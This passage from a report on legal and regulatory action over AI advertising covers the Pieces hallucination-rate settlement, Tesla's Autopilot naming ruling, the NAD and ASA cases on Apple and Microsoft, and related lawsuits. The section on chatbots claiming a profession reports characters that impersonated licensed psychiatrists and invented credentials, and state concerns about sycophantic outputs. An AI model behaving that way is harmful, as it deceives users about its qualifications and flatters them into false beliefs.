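The figures also did not show what the company was counting. If it counted summaries, a rate of 1 per 100,000 would mean about 54 bad summaries among 5.4 million. If it counted individual statements, and each summary contained 20, there would be about 1,080 bad statements.

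The state relied on the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Attorney General Ken Paxton called the metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals, Healthcare Dive reported. His office did not publish its own error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the state found a higher rate of severe errors than Pieces had reported or too little testing. By contrast, anyone could compare the advertised figure in the Workado case with published test results. Too little testing by Pieces would have been a serious problem by itself, since supporting a claim as strong as the company's takes about 300,000 error-free notes.

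Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the settlement. The press release refers to false statements about "accuracy and safety" and to a risk to the public, while Pieces says the settlement focused solely on the hallucination rate. The company's objection has some merit with respect to the allegations, but some of the duties it accepted concern risks to patients.

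The settlement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that the attorney general can accept instead of taking a company to trial. It is not an admission of wrongdoing, and Pieces paid no fine. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General settles with healthcare AI firm over false claims* (2024) notes that the Texas statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. If Pieces breaks the promise, Texas law treats the breach as prima facie evidence of a new violation, which is enough to prove the violation unless the company rebuts it. The duties last five years, compared with 20 for Workado, and Pieces can ask the attorney general to end them after one year.

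#### Disclose the method or hire an auditor

Under the settlement, Pieces may still advertise accuracy metrics if it clearly and conspicuously discloses what each metric means and how the company calculated it. Alternatively, WilmerHale explains, Pieces can hire an independent auditor to assess the product, but its advertising must then match the auditor's findings.

If the company publishes a severe hallucination rate again and chooses disclosure, it might explain that "severe" means an invented statement that could injure a patient if a doctor acted on it, that the rate is calculated per summary, and that an AI model screened every summary before doctors reviewed the ones it flagged. A hospital could then judge how far to trust the rate, but nobody outside the company would have checked the count.

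An audit solves that problem, since the auditor can confirm that the company counted correctly. But if the advertisement gives only the confirmed number, a hospital may never learn that the definition of "severe" leaves out, say, a wrong dose that a nurse would probably catch. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. An audited figure published with its definition would serve hospitals best, but the settlement allows this without requiring it. A small company will probably prefer disclosure to an audit because disclosure costs little and carries no risk of an unwelcome finding.

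Even so, this gives buyers more than the Workado order does, which requires neither an outside test nor published evidence.

#### What hospitals must be told

Pieces must also give current and future customers documentation about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. It has to cover

- the kinds of data and models used in training,
- the product's intended purpose, and the training staff need to use it properly,
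- its limitations, including the risk of physical or financial injury from an inaccurate output,
- misuses that make inaccurate outputs or harm more likely,
- whatever else users need to understand an output and watch for patterns of error.

The last item is perhaps the most useful. A hospital that knows the software tends to confuse a patient's current drugs with discontinued ones can tell its doctors to check the medication list first, which is much quicker than checking everything in every note equally carefully. Doctors couldn't focus their checks this way if they had only an average error rate, however accurate. However, Pieces must give the documents to its customers, the hospitals, so doctors will see them only if their hospital passes them on.

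The settlement separately bans false or unsubstantiated statements about the products' features, testing and appropriate use. This ban largely repeats existing law, but it gives Texas a specific promise to enforce.

### Tesla's product names

Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In 2022, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of using the two names to suggest that its cars drive themselves, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025).

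The DMV also objected to a claim on Tesla's website that the system was designed for short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the cars could not operate autonomously when Tesla published it and still could not in December 2025.

Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* explains that the DMV often needs an administrative law judge's approval to discipline a license holder, and that the judge hears evidence from both sides in a proceeding less formal than a trial. Judge Juliet Cox heard the Tesla case over five days in July 2025 and found both names misleading. The DMV adopted those findings on 16 December.

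Cox reasoned that a reasonable consumer would probably expect a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" to travel safely without the driver's "constant, undivided attention" (quoted by the Daily Dot), which it could not do. The name "Autopilot" is less definite. Airline pilots learn in training that they must supervise an autopilot, but many car buyers don't know this, which weakens the comparison with aviation that defenders of the name often make. Cox placed the name in a "long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

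Since 2023, California law has forbidden carmakers and dealers to name or market a driver-assistance feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous.

#### The warnings defense

Tesla's main defense was that it had told customers the truth. Its website stated that the features required "active driver supervision", and owners had to agree to a series of waivers before using Full Self-Driving, according to F&I and Showroom. Tesla later wrote in a court filing that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous" (Petrow-Cohen, 2026, *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*).

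Tesla's warnings give it a better defense than most sellers have, because they were hard to miss. But correcting a false claim before the sale does not always excuse a seller who used it to attract the buyer. Tesla's website disclaimer also covered only "currently enabled features", and a buyer who had just read about trips requiring no action from the driver could easily conclude that the limits were temporary or a legal formality.

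At various stages, Tesla also called "self-driving" an aspirational term, argued that the state had implicitly approved the names by allowing them for years, and invoked its right to free speech, according to WardsAuto's *Tesla faces sales pause in California amid autonomous probe*. The implicit-approval argument has some appeal on fairness grounds, since the DMV had long known about the names, but it has little bearing on what buyers understood them to mean.

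#### The remedy and the present position

Cox proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect. Its director, Steve Gordon, said the agency wanted to give the company "one more chance". License suspensions are rare, but the DMV took similar action against General Motors' driverless-car business in 2023.

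On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had complied, had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and would keep its licenses. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". Unlike a disclaimer further down the page, the new name corrects the claim where the buyer reads it, but "full" and "supervised" still conflict.

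Four days before that announcement, Tesla had sued the DMV in the Superior Court of California. It argues that the agency "wrongfully and baselessly" labeled it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, and it wants the right to use the old names again. The outcome may depend partly on whether a regulator can decide what a name implies from the marketing alone or needs evidence of what buyers believed. The FTC and its critics also disagree on this question.

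Tesla dropped the "Full Self-Driving" brand in Europe without a ruling of this kind. It did so in October 2026 to help secure approval for the system, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). It now calls the product "Assisted Driving" (Moon, 2026, *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe*). A company has much more reason to choose a modest name when it needs permission to sell than when it already has millions of cars on the road.

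Private plaintiffs have had mixed results with similar arguments. In August 2025 a Miami jury awarded $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot bent down to look for a dropped phone and killed a 22-year-old woman. The jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, Insurance Journal (2026) reported, and Tesla's appeal was pending in July, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia sided with the company. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that Tesla settled another fatal crash case in September 2026, after the judge had called the name "plausibly misleading". In October an appeals court ruled that California customers could not sue as a class because they had not all seen the same statement before buying,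 according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the customers have asked the full court to reconsider. The DMV did not face this problem because it only had to show how a reasonable consumer would understand the names.

### Chatbots that claim a profession

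A chatbot's statement that it is a psychiatrist is also a claim about competence, but it may appear only in a conversation, and the company may never have written it. In August 2025, Paxton began investigating Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, which both let users create chatbot characters and talk to them. His office accused the services of misleadingly presenting themselves as mental health tools, and said that chatbots had impersonated licensed professionals and invented qualifications.

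Like Tesla, both companies pointed to their disclaimers. Meta cited labels stating that an AI had written the responses, and Character.AI cited notices telling users not to rely on its characters for professional advice. These disclaimers have more to overcome than Tesla's because the chatbot itself can contradict them. If a user asks whether the therapist is real and the chatbot replies that it has a license, that specific answer is likely to be more convincing than the general notice above it.

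Pennsylvania relied on a different law, its rules against practicing medicine without a license, when it sued Character.AI in May 2026. It alleged that a character had claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in the state and had supplied an invalid license number. Under those rules, the state did not have to prove that the company had advertised good medical advice, or that the advice was bad. Character.AI can still argue that users understand its characters to be fiction, but that argument is less plausible for a character that claims to be a doctor and asks about symptoms than for one that is obviously invented.

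Several state legislatures have banned specific claims about AI health care. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits companies from using words that imply a licensed person is providing an AI system's health advice. The law applies to the system's "functionality" as well as its advertising, so it also covers what a chatbot tells users. Nevada prohibits AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care, with penalties of up to $15,000. Illinois restricts both AI therapy and the advertising of it. Other state laws require chatbots to carry warnings.

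Good evidence is a complete defense to a deception charge that a claim lacked support, but not to a charge under these bans. A developer with an excellent clinical trial would still break California's rule by calling its chatbot a licensed therapist, which is reasonable because the statement would be false. Nevada's ban is harder to justify because it would prevent a developer from saying that its system matched professional care even if that became true. The developer would then have a serious First Amendment argument.

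#### The letter on "delusional outputs"

In December 2025 more than 40 attorneys general wrote to AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Sycophantic outputs flatter users or agree with them too readily. The attorneys general used "delusional" for outputs that are false or likely to mislead, and warned that such outputs might violate state law. They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits, and notices to users who had received harmful outputs.

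Most of the letter concerns users who were harmed, some of them after a chatbot encouraged their false beliefs. But its position on false outputs is much broader than that of the FTC, which does not treat a hallucination alone as a violation. Taken literally, the definition covers a chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong, as every chatbot sometimes does. The letter creates no new duties, and to win a case, a state would probably have to show more than a false output, such as an advertisement that promised reliability or a known fault that the company concealed.

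### Medical devices and checks before sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually examines performance claims for AI medical devices before they go on sale. The manufacturer states the device's intended use and submits evidence for it, often including sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data was not used in training. Most manufacturers have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, while new or riskier kinds of device go through a fuller review. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, after a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4 percent of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5 percent of those without it. A doctor therefore knows the task, the patients and both error rates before using the device.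 Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future software changes in advance. Premarket review is slower and more expensive than letting companies sell first, and a comparison with an older device can be much less demanding than a new trial. Much health software is also exempt because Congress excluded several categories from the definition of a medical device in 2016, including some administrative tools and some software that supports doctors' decisions.

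## Advertising standards bodies

The advertising industry polices itself through the National Advertising Division (NAD) in the United States and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) in the United Kingdom. Neither body can impose fines, but in 2025 NAD got Apple and Microsoft to agree to change their AI advertising. Both are far larger than any company in the FTC's cases over what AI products can do.

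### How a case runs

The advertising industry set up the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971, together with an appeals panel, the National Advertising Review Board. BBB National Programs, a nonprofit, now runs both. Competitors bring many of the cases, but NAD's staff also monitor advertising and can open cases themselves, as they did with Apple and Microsoft.

The advertiser has to produce evidence for its claims. NAD uses the FTC's reasonable-basis test and holds a company responsible for every message people could reasonably take from an advertisement, intended or not. If nobody supplies a reliable consumer survey, NAD decides for itself what the advertisement conveys. Sayyed wants the FTC to be more cautious about interpreting advertisements this way. The practice is easier to defend at NAD because a company can reject NAD's reading without breaking the law.

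NAD has a fast track that aims to resolve simple disputes within 20 business days, but ordinary cases take months. An advertiser that loses can appeal to the review board. If an advertiser refuses to take part or ignores the result, NAD can refer the matter to the FTC, which decides independently whether to investigate.

In Britain, the ASA applies a code written by its sister body, the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP). Anyone can complain, and one complaint is enough to start a case. But most of the ASA's work now starts with its own software, which collects online ads and uses machine-learning models to pick out likely breaches for staff to review. The system scanned 28 million ads in 2024 and had a target of 50 million for 2025, according to Peters & Peters' *AI advertising and green claims* (2026). Higgs LLP's *Is your advertising ready for the ASA's AI monitoring system?* reports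 that the ASA acted on 33,903 ads in one year and found 94 percent of them through this monitoring.

British advertisers must hold documentary evidence for an objective claim before they publish it, according to CTPA's *ASA Ruling on Misleading Clinically Proven Claim* (2026), which describes a case about a skin serum. The rule closely resembles the American substantiation requirement, and the ASA can rule against a company that does not hold suitable evidence. CAP's code allows small print to clarify a claim but not to contradict it.

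The ASA's advice page *AI as a marketing term* warns advertisers that they can't simply blame a third-party developer if a product doesn't work as promised, or plead that they don't know how to test it. The code also covers advertising to businesses. Of about 16,000 different ads using the term "AI" that the ASA collected in the summer of 2024, 68 percent were for business products, according to its *‘AI’ as a Marketing Term* (2024).

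Many British cases end without a formal ruling. On 11 November 2026, the ASA published six rulings, five of them against the advertiser, and listed seven other cases as informally resolved (*Rulings*, 2026). It named the companies in the informal cases but didn't describe their claims, so customers can't learn what was wrong with those claims.

### Apple Intelligence and "Available Now"

Apple announced a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence in June 2024 and advertised them with the iPhone 16, which went on sale that September. The phone had none of them at launch. The National Advertising Division's *Apple Intelligence* (2025) gives the dates on which they arrived:

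- the first Apple Intelligence software on 28 October 2024,
- the image tools and the link to ChatGPT on 11 December,
- Priority Notifications, which moves important messages to the top of the list, on 31 March 2025.

Apple had still not released a more capable version of Siri, its voice assistant, when the National Advertising Division (NAD) closed the case on 10 April. The new version was meant to understand what was on the screen, use the user's personal information and carry out tasks across several apps.

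Apple's web page had the words "Available Now" at the top, above descriptions of all these features. NAD found that the layout implied that every listed feature came with the phone. Apple submitted product demonstrations, support pages and press releases that showed how the features worked, but the question was whether a buyer could use them on the day the claim appeared.

Apple also pointed to a footnote at the bottom of the page, which said some features would arrive "in the coming months". NAD rejected the footnote because it was small, was far from the claim and contradicted it. Under an earlier NAD decision about AT&T's fiber service, a seller whose product is "less available than available" must state that limit in the main claim.

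During the inquiry, Apple added a bold sentence under each Siri description stating that the feature was in development and would come with a future update, and NAD accepted this. Apple also permanently withdrew a commercial that showed the new Siri at work. NAD doesn't review claims that a company has permanently withdrawn, so it never decided whether the demonstration was misleading. Apple said it disagreed with the findings about features users already had, but would follow the recommendations.

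The case was easy to decide because it involved no accuracy measurement. Release dates are public, and a feature can't work as described before customers can use it.

### Microsoft Copilot and the productivity survey

Microsoft's case was harder because Copilot, an AI assistant inside Word, Excel and other Microsoft programs, did much of what Microsoft advertised. Microsoft sells Copilot to businesses as an add-on. It told the National Advertising Division (NAD) that customers typically spend about nine months in the sales process, with an account manager to answer their questions. NAD concluded in *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) that such conversations cannot correct a misleading claim that drew the customer in.

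NAD looked first at claims about summarizing and rewriting files. It read them as a promise that Copilot had no important limits on file size, although support pages gave limits of 80,000 words for summaries and 3,000 for rewriting. Microsoft produced records from a typical work week showing that very few requests failed or returned truncated results because a file was too large. Few customers had complained. NAD concluded that the limits did not affect how people used the product, and asked for no change. The usage records are better evidence than the low number of complaints because they include failures that users didn't notice, but they would still leave out people who had learned not to try long files.

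NAD was less favorable to Microsoft's use of the word "seamlessly". Microsoft used the name Copilot both for the assistant inside each program and for Business Chat, a separate chatbot that could produce only text. A user who asked Business Chat for slides had to copy the result into PowerPoint by hand. NAD recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose this limitation.

The last dispute was over productivity. Microsoft had advertised that users finished everyday tasks 29 percent faster and first drafts 43 percent faster, and that companies could expect a return of 112 to 457 percent over three years. It withdrew these claims during the inquiry, so NAD did not examine the evidence for them. The remaining claim was that 67 percent of users "say they are more productive" after 6 weeks, 70 percent after 10 and 75 percent after longer use.

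The percentages came from a survey in which 885 people who used Copilot at work rated their agreement with statements about its benefits on a scale from 1 to 5. NAD found that the survey showed how productive users felt and did not support an objective claim about productivity. NAD thought the word "say" did not make this distinction clear enough, because the exact percentages and weeks made the statement look like a measurement. NAD recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. Microsoft disagreed about the phrasing but agreed to follow the recommendations.

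#### Why an impression is not a measurement

Microsoft had a reasonable argument. The sentence was literally true, many business readers know what "users say" means, and people who see no benefit in a tool will stop using it. But Microsoft published the sentence in an article about AI and time savings, where a reader would probably take it as evidence that the savings were real.

The survey can't show that, partly because agreement on a five-point scale has no unit. Someone who saves two minutes a week and someone who saves a day can both choose "agree". NAD added that people know Copilot is supposed to make them productive, which may influence their answers. Users may also misjudge the time. If an assistant drafts a report in 5 minutes and the user spends 60 minutes checking and correcting it, the job takes 5 minutes longer than the 60 it would have taken by hand. The user may well remember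 the quick draft better than the corrections.

The rise from 67 to 75 percent could also have occurred because some users who did not feel more productive stopped using Copilot. The survey compared people who had used it for different lengths of time. If 67 of 100 new users feel more productive and 11 of the other 33 stop using it within ten weeks, then 67 of the remaining 89, or 75 percent, feel more productive, although nobody has changed their mind. NAD's decision does not show that this happened, but the survey results, as NAD describes them, do not rule it out.

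To measure productivity, a company could give Copilot to a random half of a group of workers, set everyone the same tasks, and record how long each worker takes to produce a finished, corrected result. Graders who don't know which workers had Copilot would then check the quality. This would cost more than a questionnaire, but not much for a company of Microsoft's size.

*Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* (Ticong, 2025) reports that staff at Britain's Department for Business and Trade were largely satisfied with Copilot when the department tried it, but the trial produced no evidence that it made them more productive. The department relied partly on diaries and interviews, which are self-reports, so the result does not prove that there was no gain. The version of Copilot it tested is now more than a year old.

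The same mistake is possible with accuracy claims. A seller could truthfully report that 90 percent of users find its chatbot's answers accurate, even if neither the seller nor the users had checked any of the answers.

### ASA rulings on AI products

The ASA judges advertisements and will not comment on what an AI product does after someone buys it. In its advice on AI assistants, *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, the ASA treats productivity as a vague idea and accepts that some claims about it may be puffery. It once took that view of a car insurance ad that promised to solve people's problems. Microsoft's percentages would be much harder to excuse as puffery.

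GTO Hero sold a poker app that calculates the mathematically best move. Its January 2025 Reddit ad promised "real time" AI assistance and appeared to show the app being used in a live game for money. Some poker sites ban such help and may confiscate a player's funds. The company told the ASA that other sites allow it, that people could also use the app against a computer, and that its home page warned against use in live play. In *GTOHero Ltd*, the ASA found the ad misleading because the warning was in small text and contradicted what the ad showed. The finding did not depend on the quality of the app's poker advice.

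Maxxing, an app that claims to use AI to make people more attractive, advertised on Meta's platforms in the spring of 2026. One ad showed a girl whose photograph the app scored at 5.4 out of 10 for attractiveness, followed by a woman scored at 9.8 "After Maxxing". The two appeared to be different people. According to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) ruling *Glow Up LLC*, the company sent no evidence and did not reply to the ASA. The ASA ruled that the before-and-after images were misleading and that the ads exploited young people's insecurities. It did not consider what a score of 9.8 could mean, or whether the app would give the same photograph the same score twice.

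Wiggin's *AI robotic dog ad ruled misleading* reports that the ASA upheld 22 complaints from shoppers in March 2026 about an ad for a robot dog that supposedly behaved "exactly like a real puppy".

The ASA's ruling *HealthTracker Apps* (2026) may matter for AI companies, although the app involved was not sold as AI. Ads for Blood Pressure Monitor App showed a digital monitor with readings, but the app only stored numbers that users typed in. The company admitted this and blamed Google's advertising system, which had generated the ads automatically from material in the company's account, but the ASA still ruled against it. A company that lets AI write its ads will probably have to answer for any made-up accuracy claims in them.

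None of these rulings depended on an error rate, though the ASA's advice describes a case that would. If a diet app claims to work out the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, the advertiser would need evidence of how accurate those estimates are. NAD has also seldom evaluated technical evidence of this kind. Katten's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* identifies only one of NAD's 2025 decisions as directly evaluating the technical evidence for an "AI-powered" claim.

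### Speed, reach and sanctions

Self-regulators can be faster than agencies, but they are often too slow for a product launch. NAD finished the Apple case about seven months after the iPhone 16 went on sale, and ten days after Apple released the last of the features other than Siri. The ASA took almost eight months from first seeing the blood pressure ads to publishing its ruling. One ruling from October 2025 took two and a half years, according to Mondaq's *ASA monthly insights October 2025* (2025). For comparison, the FTC's final order against Workado came 14 months after the company stopped making its 98 percent claim, and California's case against Tesla lasted more than three years.

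NAD can get large companies to change their claims partly because it asks for little else. Apple had to edit a web page, but it didn't have to admit wrongdoing, pay anything or accept 20 years of supervision, so it had little reason to fight. The FTC would have had to prepare for a trial against a company that could afford one. But an FTC order is a stronger deterrent to later violations, since each one can bring a fine, while breaking a promise to NAD risks only a referral and some bad publicity.

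Critics of voluntary systems argue that such weak sanctions will not deter a determined seller. NAD has long reported compliance with its decisions above 90 percent, and Apple and Microsoft both agreed to comply with findings they disputed. But both companies have reputations to protect, and the percentage excludes sellers that NAD never examines. Maxxing's silence shows that a formal letter can achieve little when a company doesn't care about the regulator's opinion.

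The ASA has somewhat more ways to enforce its rulings. It can ask platforms to remove paid ads without needing the advertiser's cooperation, and it can refer repeat offenders to Trading Standards, the local consumer protection service, or to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. NutraIngredients' *AI clampdown on ‘faux-zempic’ claims* (2025) quotes one commentator who thinks that frequent rulings may make each one less embarrassing, but that retailers and investors can still find them years later. That would worry a company seeking investment more than the maker of a short-lived app.

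Neither body gets customers their money back. People who had bought an iPhone for the new Siri received no money from NAD's decision and had to rely on a class action that Apple later settled for $250 million, according to Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026).

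## Lawsuits by customers, competitors and investors

Unlike the FTC or NAD, private plaintiffs such as the iPhone buyers who settled with Apple usually have to show that they lost something themselves. Customers say they paid too much, competitors say they lost sales, and investors say they bought shares at an inflated price.

Private plaintiffs must also generally prove that the claim was false or misleading. The FTC can win by showing that a seller had no adequate evidence for its number, but California courts don't let customers sue on that basis, and federal courts mostly don't let competitors do so either. Someone therefore has to test the product, though disproving a strong claim can take much less testing than proving it. If a clinical note tool made one severe error per 100,000 notes, a random sample of 1,000 notes would have only about a 1 percent chance of containing one, so finding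 one would suggest that the true error rate is higher.

### Customers and the Siri settlement

Apple postponed the new Siri indefinitely on 7 March 2025, according to MacTech's *Apple to pay $250 million to settle class action lawsuit* (2026). Twelve days later, an iPhone buyer, Peter Landsheft, sued Apple in federal court in San Jose for false advertising and unfair competition, Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* (2025) reported. Seven related suits followed. The complaint called the new Siri the centerpiece of Apple's campaign, according to *$250 Million Settlement Proposed in Apple AI False Advertising Case* by Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, one of the buyers' law firms.

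The suit relied on California's consumer protection laws, which require a buyer to show that the advertising was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, that the buyer relied on it, and that the buyer lost money as a result. The financial loss was hard to show because the phones worked. The buyers argued that Apple had misled them into paying a price premium, according to The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026). Under that argument, their loss would be the difference between what they paid and what the phone would have sold for without the promise.

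Loeb & Loeb put the alleged damages at about $2.26 billion, based on 37 million devices at an average price of roughly $1,110. That is about $61 per phone, or 5.5 percent of the price. Economists often estimate such premiums with surveys in which people choose between imaginary products with different features and prices. They could use the same method for an accuracy figure by asking teachers what they would pay for a detector that is right 98 percent of the time and for one that is right 75 percent of the time.

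#### Apple's defense

Apple denies wrongdoing, and no court has found it liable, according to *Apple Intelligence False Advertising*, a page by Landsheft's lawyers at Clarkson Law Firm. When the buyers' lawyers asked the court to approve the settlement, they cited Apple's use of many "non-traditional channels" for marketing and the timing of the features' eventual release as reasons they might have lost, according to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*.

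One risk is that the buyers may not be able to sue as a class, since people who saw different advertisements may not have relied on the same claim. Tesla's California customers lost their class action for that reason. Another risk is that the buyers' losses may shrink if Apple adds more Siri features in free updates, as it expects to, because a buyer who gets a feature two years late has lost less than one who never gets it.

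A case about accuracy would have been harder for the buyers. They could use public announcements to show that Apple had not released the new Siri. If Apple had released it on time but it had misunderstood a third of requests, the buyers would have had to prove what level of performance the advertisements had promised.

#### The payments

The settlement covers US buyers of an iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. They can claim $25 per device, adjustable up to $95, without a receipt, until 21 December 2026 (Levine, 2026, *Apple Intelligence Settlement*). The court approved the deal in July (Miller, 2026, *Apple Siri settlement*), though the Clarkson Law Firm calls that approval preliminary. By November, the estimated payment was at least $61 per device, to arrive in 2027 (GadgetBond, 2026, *Apple Siri AI settlement could pay $61 per iPhone*).

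At $61 each, the $250 million settlement would cover about 4.1 million of the 37 million phones, or 11 percent, before legal fees. People who file a claim would therefore recover about as much as the average overpayment alleged, while buyers of the other phones would get nothing. If every buyer filed, each would get less than $7 per phone.

#### Breach of warranty

A customer can also sue for breach of warranty. Under the commercial code that nearly every US state has adopted, a seller's factual statement about goods becomes an express warranty if it is part of the basis of the bargain. The buyer doesn't have to show that the seller knew the statement was false. A claim that a product is "98 percent accurate" could be an express warranty, unlike general praise such as "you'll love it".

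Sellers usually rely on the written contract, which may provide that the software comes "as is", that the advertising is not part of the agreement, or that the seller will owe no more than the fees the customer has paid. Courts are reluctant to let a general disclaimer cancel a specific promise in the same contract, but a seller can more easily exclude a promise that appears only on a website, especially when the customer is a business. Courts also disagree about whether online software counts as "goods".

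### Competitors and the Lanham Act

The Lanham Act, a federal law best known for protecting trademarks, also lets companies, but not consumers, sue over false advertising that hurts their sales or reputation. The company suing must show that a commercial advertisement contained a false or misleading statement of fact, that the statement deceived or tended to deceive a substantial part of its audience on a point that matters to buyers, and that the company was harmed or probably will be.

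When a competitor sues over a literally false statement, the court generally presumes that the statement deceived people. In a dispute over obesity drugs, a judge applied a presumption in Eli Lilly's favor because the company had adequately alleged literal falsity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Eli Lilly Suit Over ‘Personalized’ Obesity Drugs Gets Go-Ahead* (2025). If the statement is true but misleading, the competitor usually needs a survey of how the audience understood it.

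Surveys help competitors more than consumers in false advertising suits. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet, in *consumer false advertising plaintiffs can't use surveys the way competitors can*, discusses a suit by shoppers who said a label implied that the pasta was made in Italy. The court refused to let consumers sue over every label that could be read to make a concrete false claim. Tushnet notes that competitors can sue over such a label if enough people read it that way. A rival legal publisher might therefore need only a survey showing that many lawyers understood "hallucination-free linked legal citations" to mean reliable answers. In a customer's suit, the court might first look at what the rest of the advertisement said.

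#### Why a competitor can prove a loss

Suppose two companies each charge clinics $500 a month for software that writes medical notes, and one falsely advertises 99 percent accuracy. Forty clinics switch to that company from its honest rival and cite the accuracy figure as their reason. The honest company can show a judge the 40 cancellations, the clinics' stated reasons and $20,000 a month in lost revenue. Each clinic that switched would struggle to value its own loss. The software works most of the time, so the clinic would have to work out what the extra errors cost it or how much less it would have paid had it known about them.

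An honest company that loses customers to a competitor's overstated accuracy claims knows how to test such software and has a strong financial reason to pay for a test. Its case is weaker in a crowded market, because those customers might have left for another seller anyway.

Even a competitor with good evidence of falsity can fail to prove harm. CareDx and Natera sell blood tests for kidney transplant patients, and CareDx sued over advertisements that called Natera's test more accurate. A jury awarded CareDx nearly $45 million in 2022, but the trial judge struck out the damages. In a brief supporting CareDx's request for a rehearing on appeal, Roberts and Tushnet (2025) object that the appeals panel's opinion seems to prevent juries from inferring harm from circumstantial evidence, such as a company's decision to build a campaign around a claim it knew was false. The objection seems right,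 since a company would hardly spend money on a false claim it expected buyers to ignore. But this shows only that the company thought the claim would work, not how many sales the rival lost.

#### When criticism counts as advertising

Lanham Act suits can also threaten people who test products. DoubleVerify, which sells tools for checking online advertising, sued a competitor, Adalytics, over a critical report. Tushnet (2026) reports in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* that the court thought the report read more like an analysis than a sales pitch. But it let most of the case continue, partly because Adalytics had said on its website that it published such work to attract business. An AI company that publishes tests of a rival's error rate could face the same argument, though a university laboratory with nothing to sell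 would have a much better defense.

### OpenEvidence and Doximity

OpenEvidence and Doximity both offer AI tools that answer doctors' medical questions. OpenEvidence sued Doximity in federal court in Massachusetts in June 2025. By October, its complaint mainly concerned unauthorized access to its platform and included claims for computer misuse and breach of contract. According to Doximity's annual report, the complaint no longer included a trade secrets claim. The report lists no false advertising claim by OpenEvidence.

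Doximity brought the Lanham Act claims as part of its counterclaims in September 2025. It accused OpenEvidence of promoting itself with false claims, Van Alstin reported in *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other*. In January 2026 the court let all of Doximity's counterclaims proceed but dismissed the false advertising claims of its subsidiary, Pathway Medical. In May it allowed Doximity to add allegations about statements OpenEvidence had made about Doximity. Doximity's quarterly report mentions no accuracy percentage among the disputed statements, so the case may have been as much about the two companies' reputations as about their tools' accuracy.

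The court paused the case on 30 June for mediation, and the companies settled in October, according to Hughes (2026) in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*. The January ruling found only that Doximity's allegations, if true, could support a claim. No judge or jury decided whether OpenEvidence's advertising was false.

Both companies also publish comparisons that show how hard such a decision could be. In Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), doctors compared its tool's answers with those of other tools in 1,315 evaluations. Doximity reports that when doctors had a preference, they favored its tool more than twice as often as the alternatives. But in 67 percent of evaluations, they called the preferred answer "nearly the same" or only a "bit better". The evaluations measured doctors' preferences, and a doctor can prefer a clear answer that leaves out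 a rare side effect.

In July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) announced that doctors chose it over all other AI chatbots combined in a Stanford-Harvard study. That month, a Stanford-Harvard benchmark called NOHARM ranked Doximity's tool first for avoiding harm to patients, according to *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026). OpenEvidence's chief executive disputed Doximity's score and complained that the tools could retake the test. The researchers had run 1,100 real cases through each system, and 76.6 percent of all harmful errors were omissions. Each company could truthfully claim a win, and a rival suing over either claim would have to prove that doctors took popularity as evidence of accuracy.

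### Statements to investors

AI washing also appears in company filings, earnings calls and presentations to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, can act without proving that any investor relied on a statement or lost money. For some charges, it only has to show carelessness.

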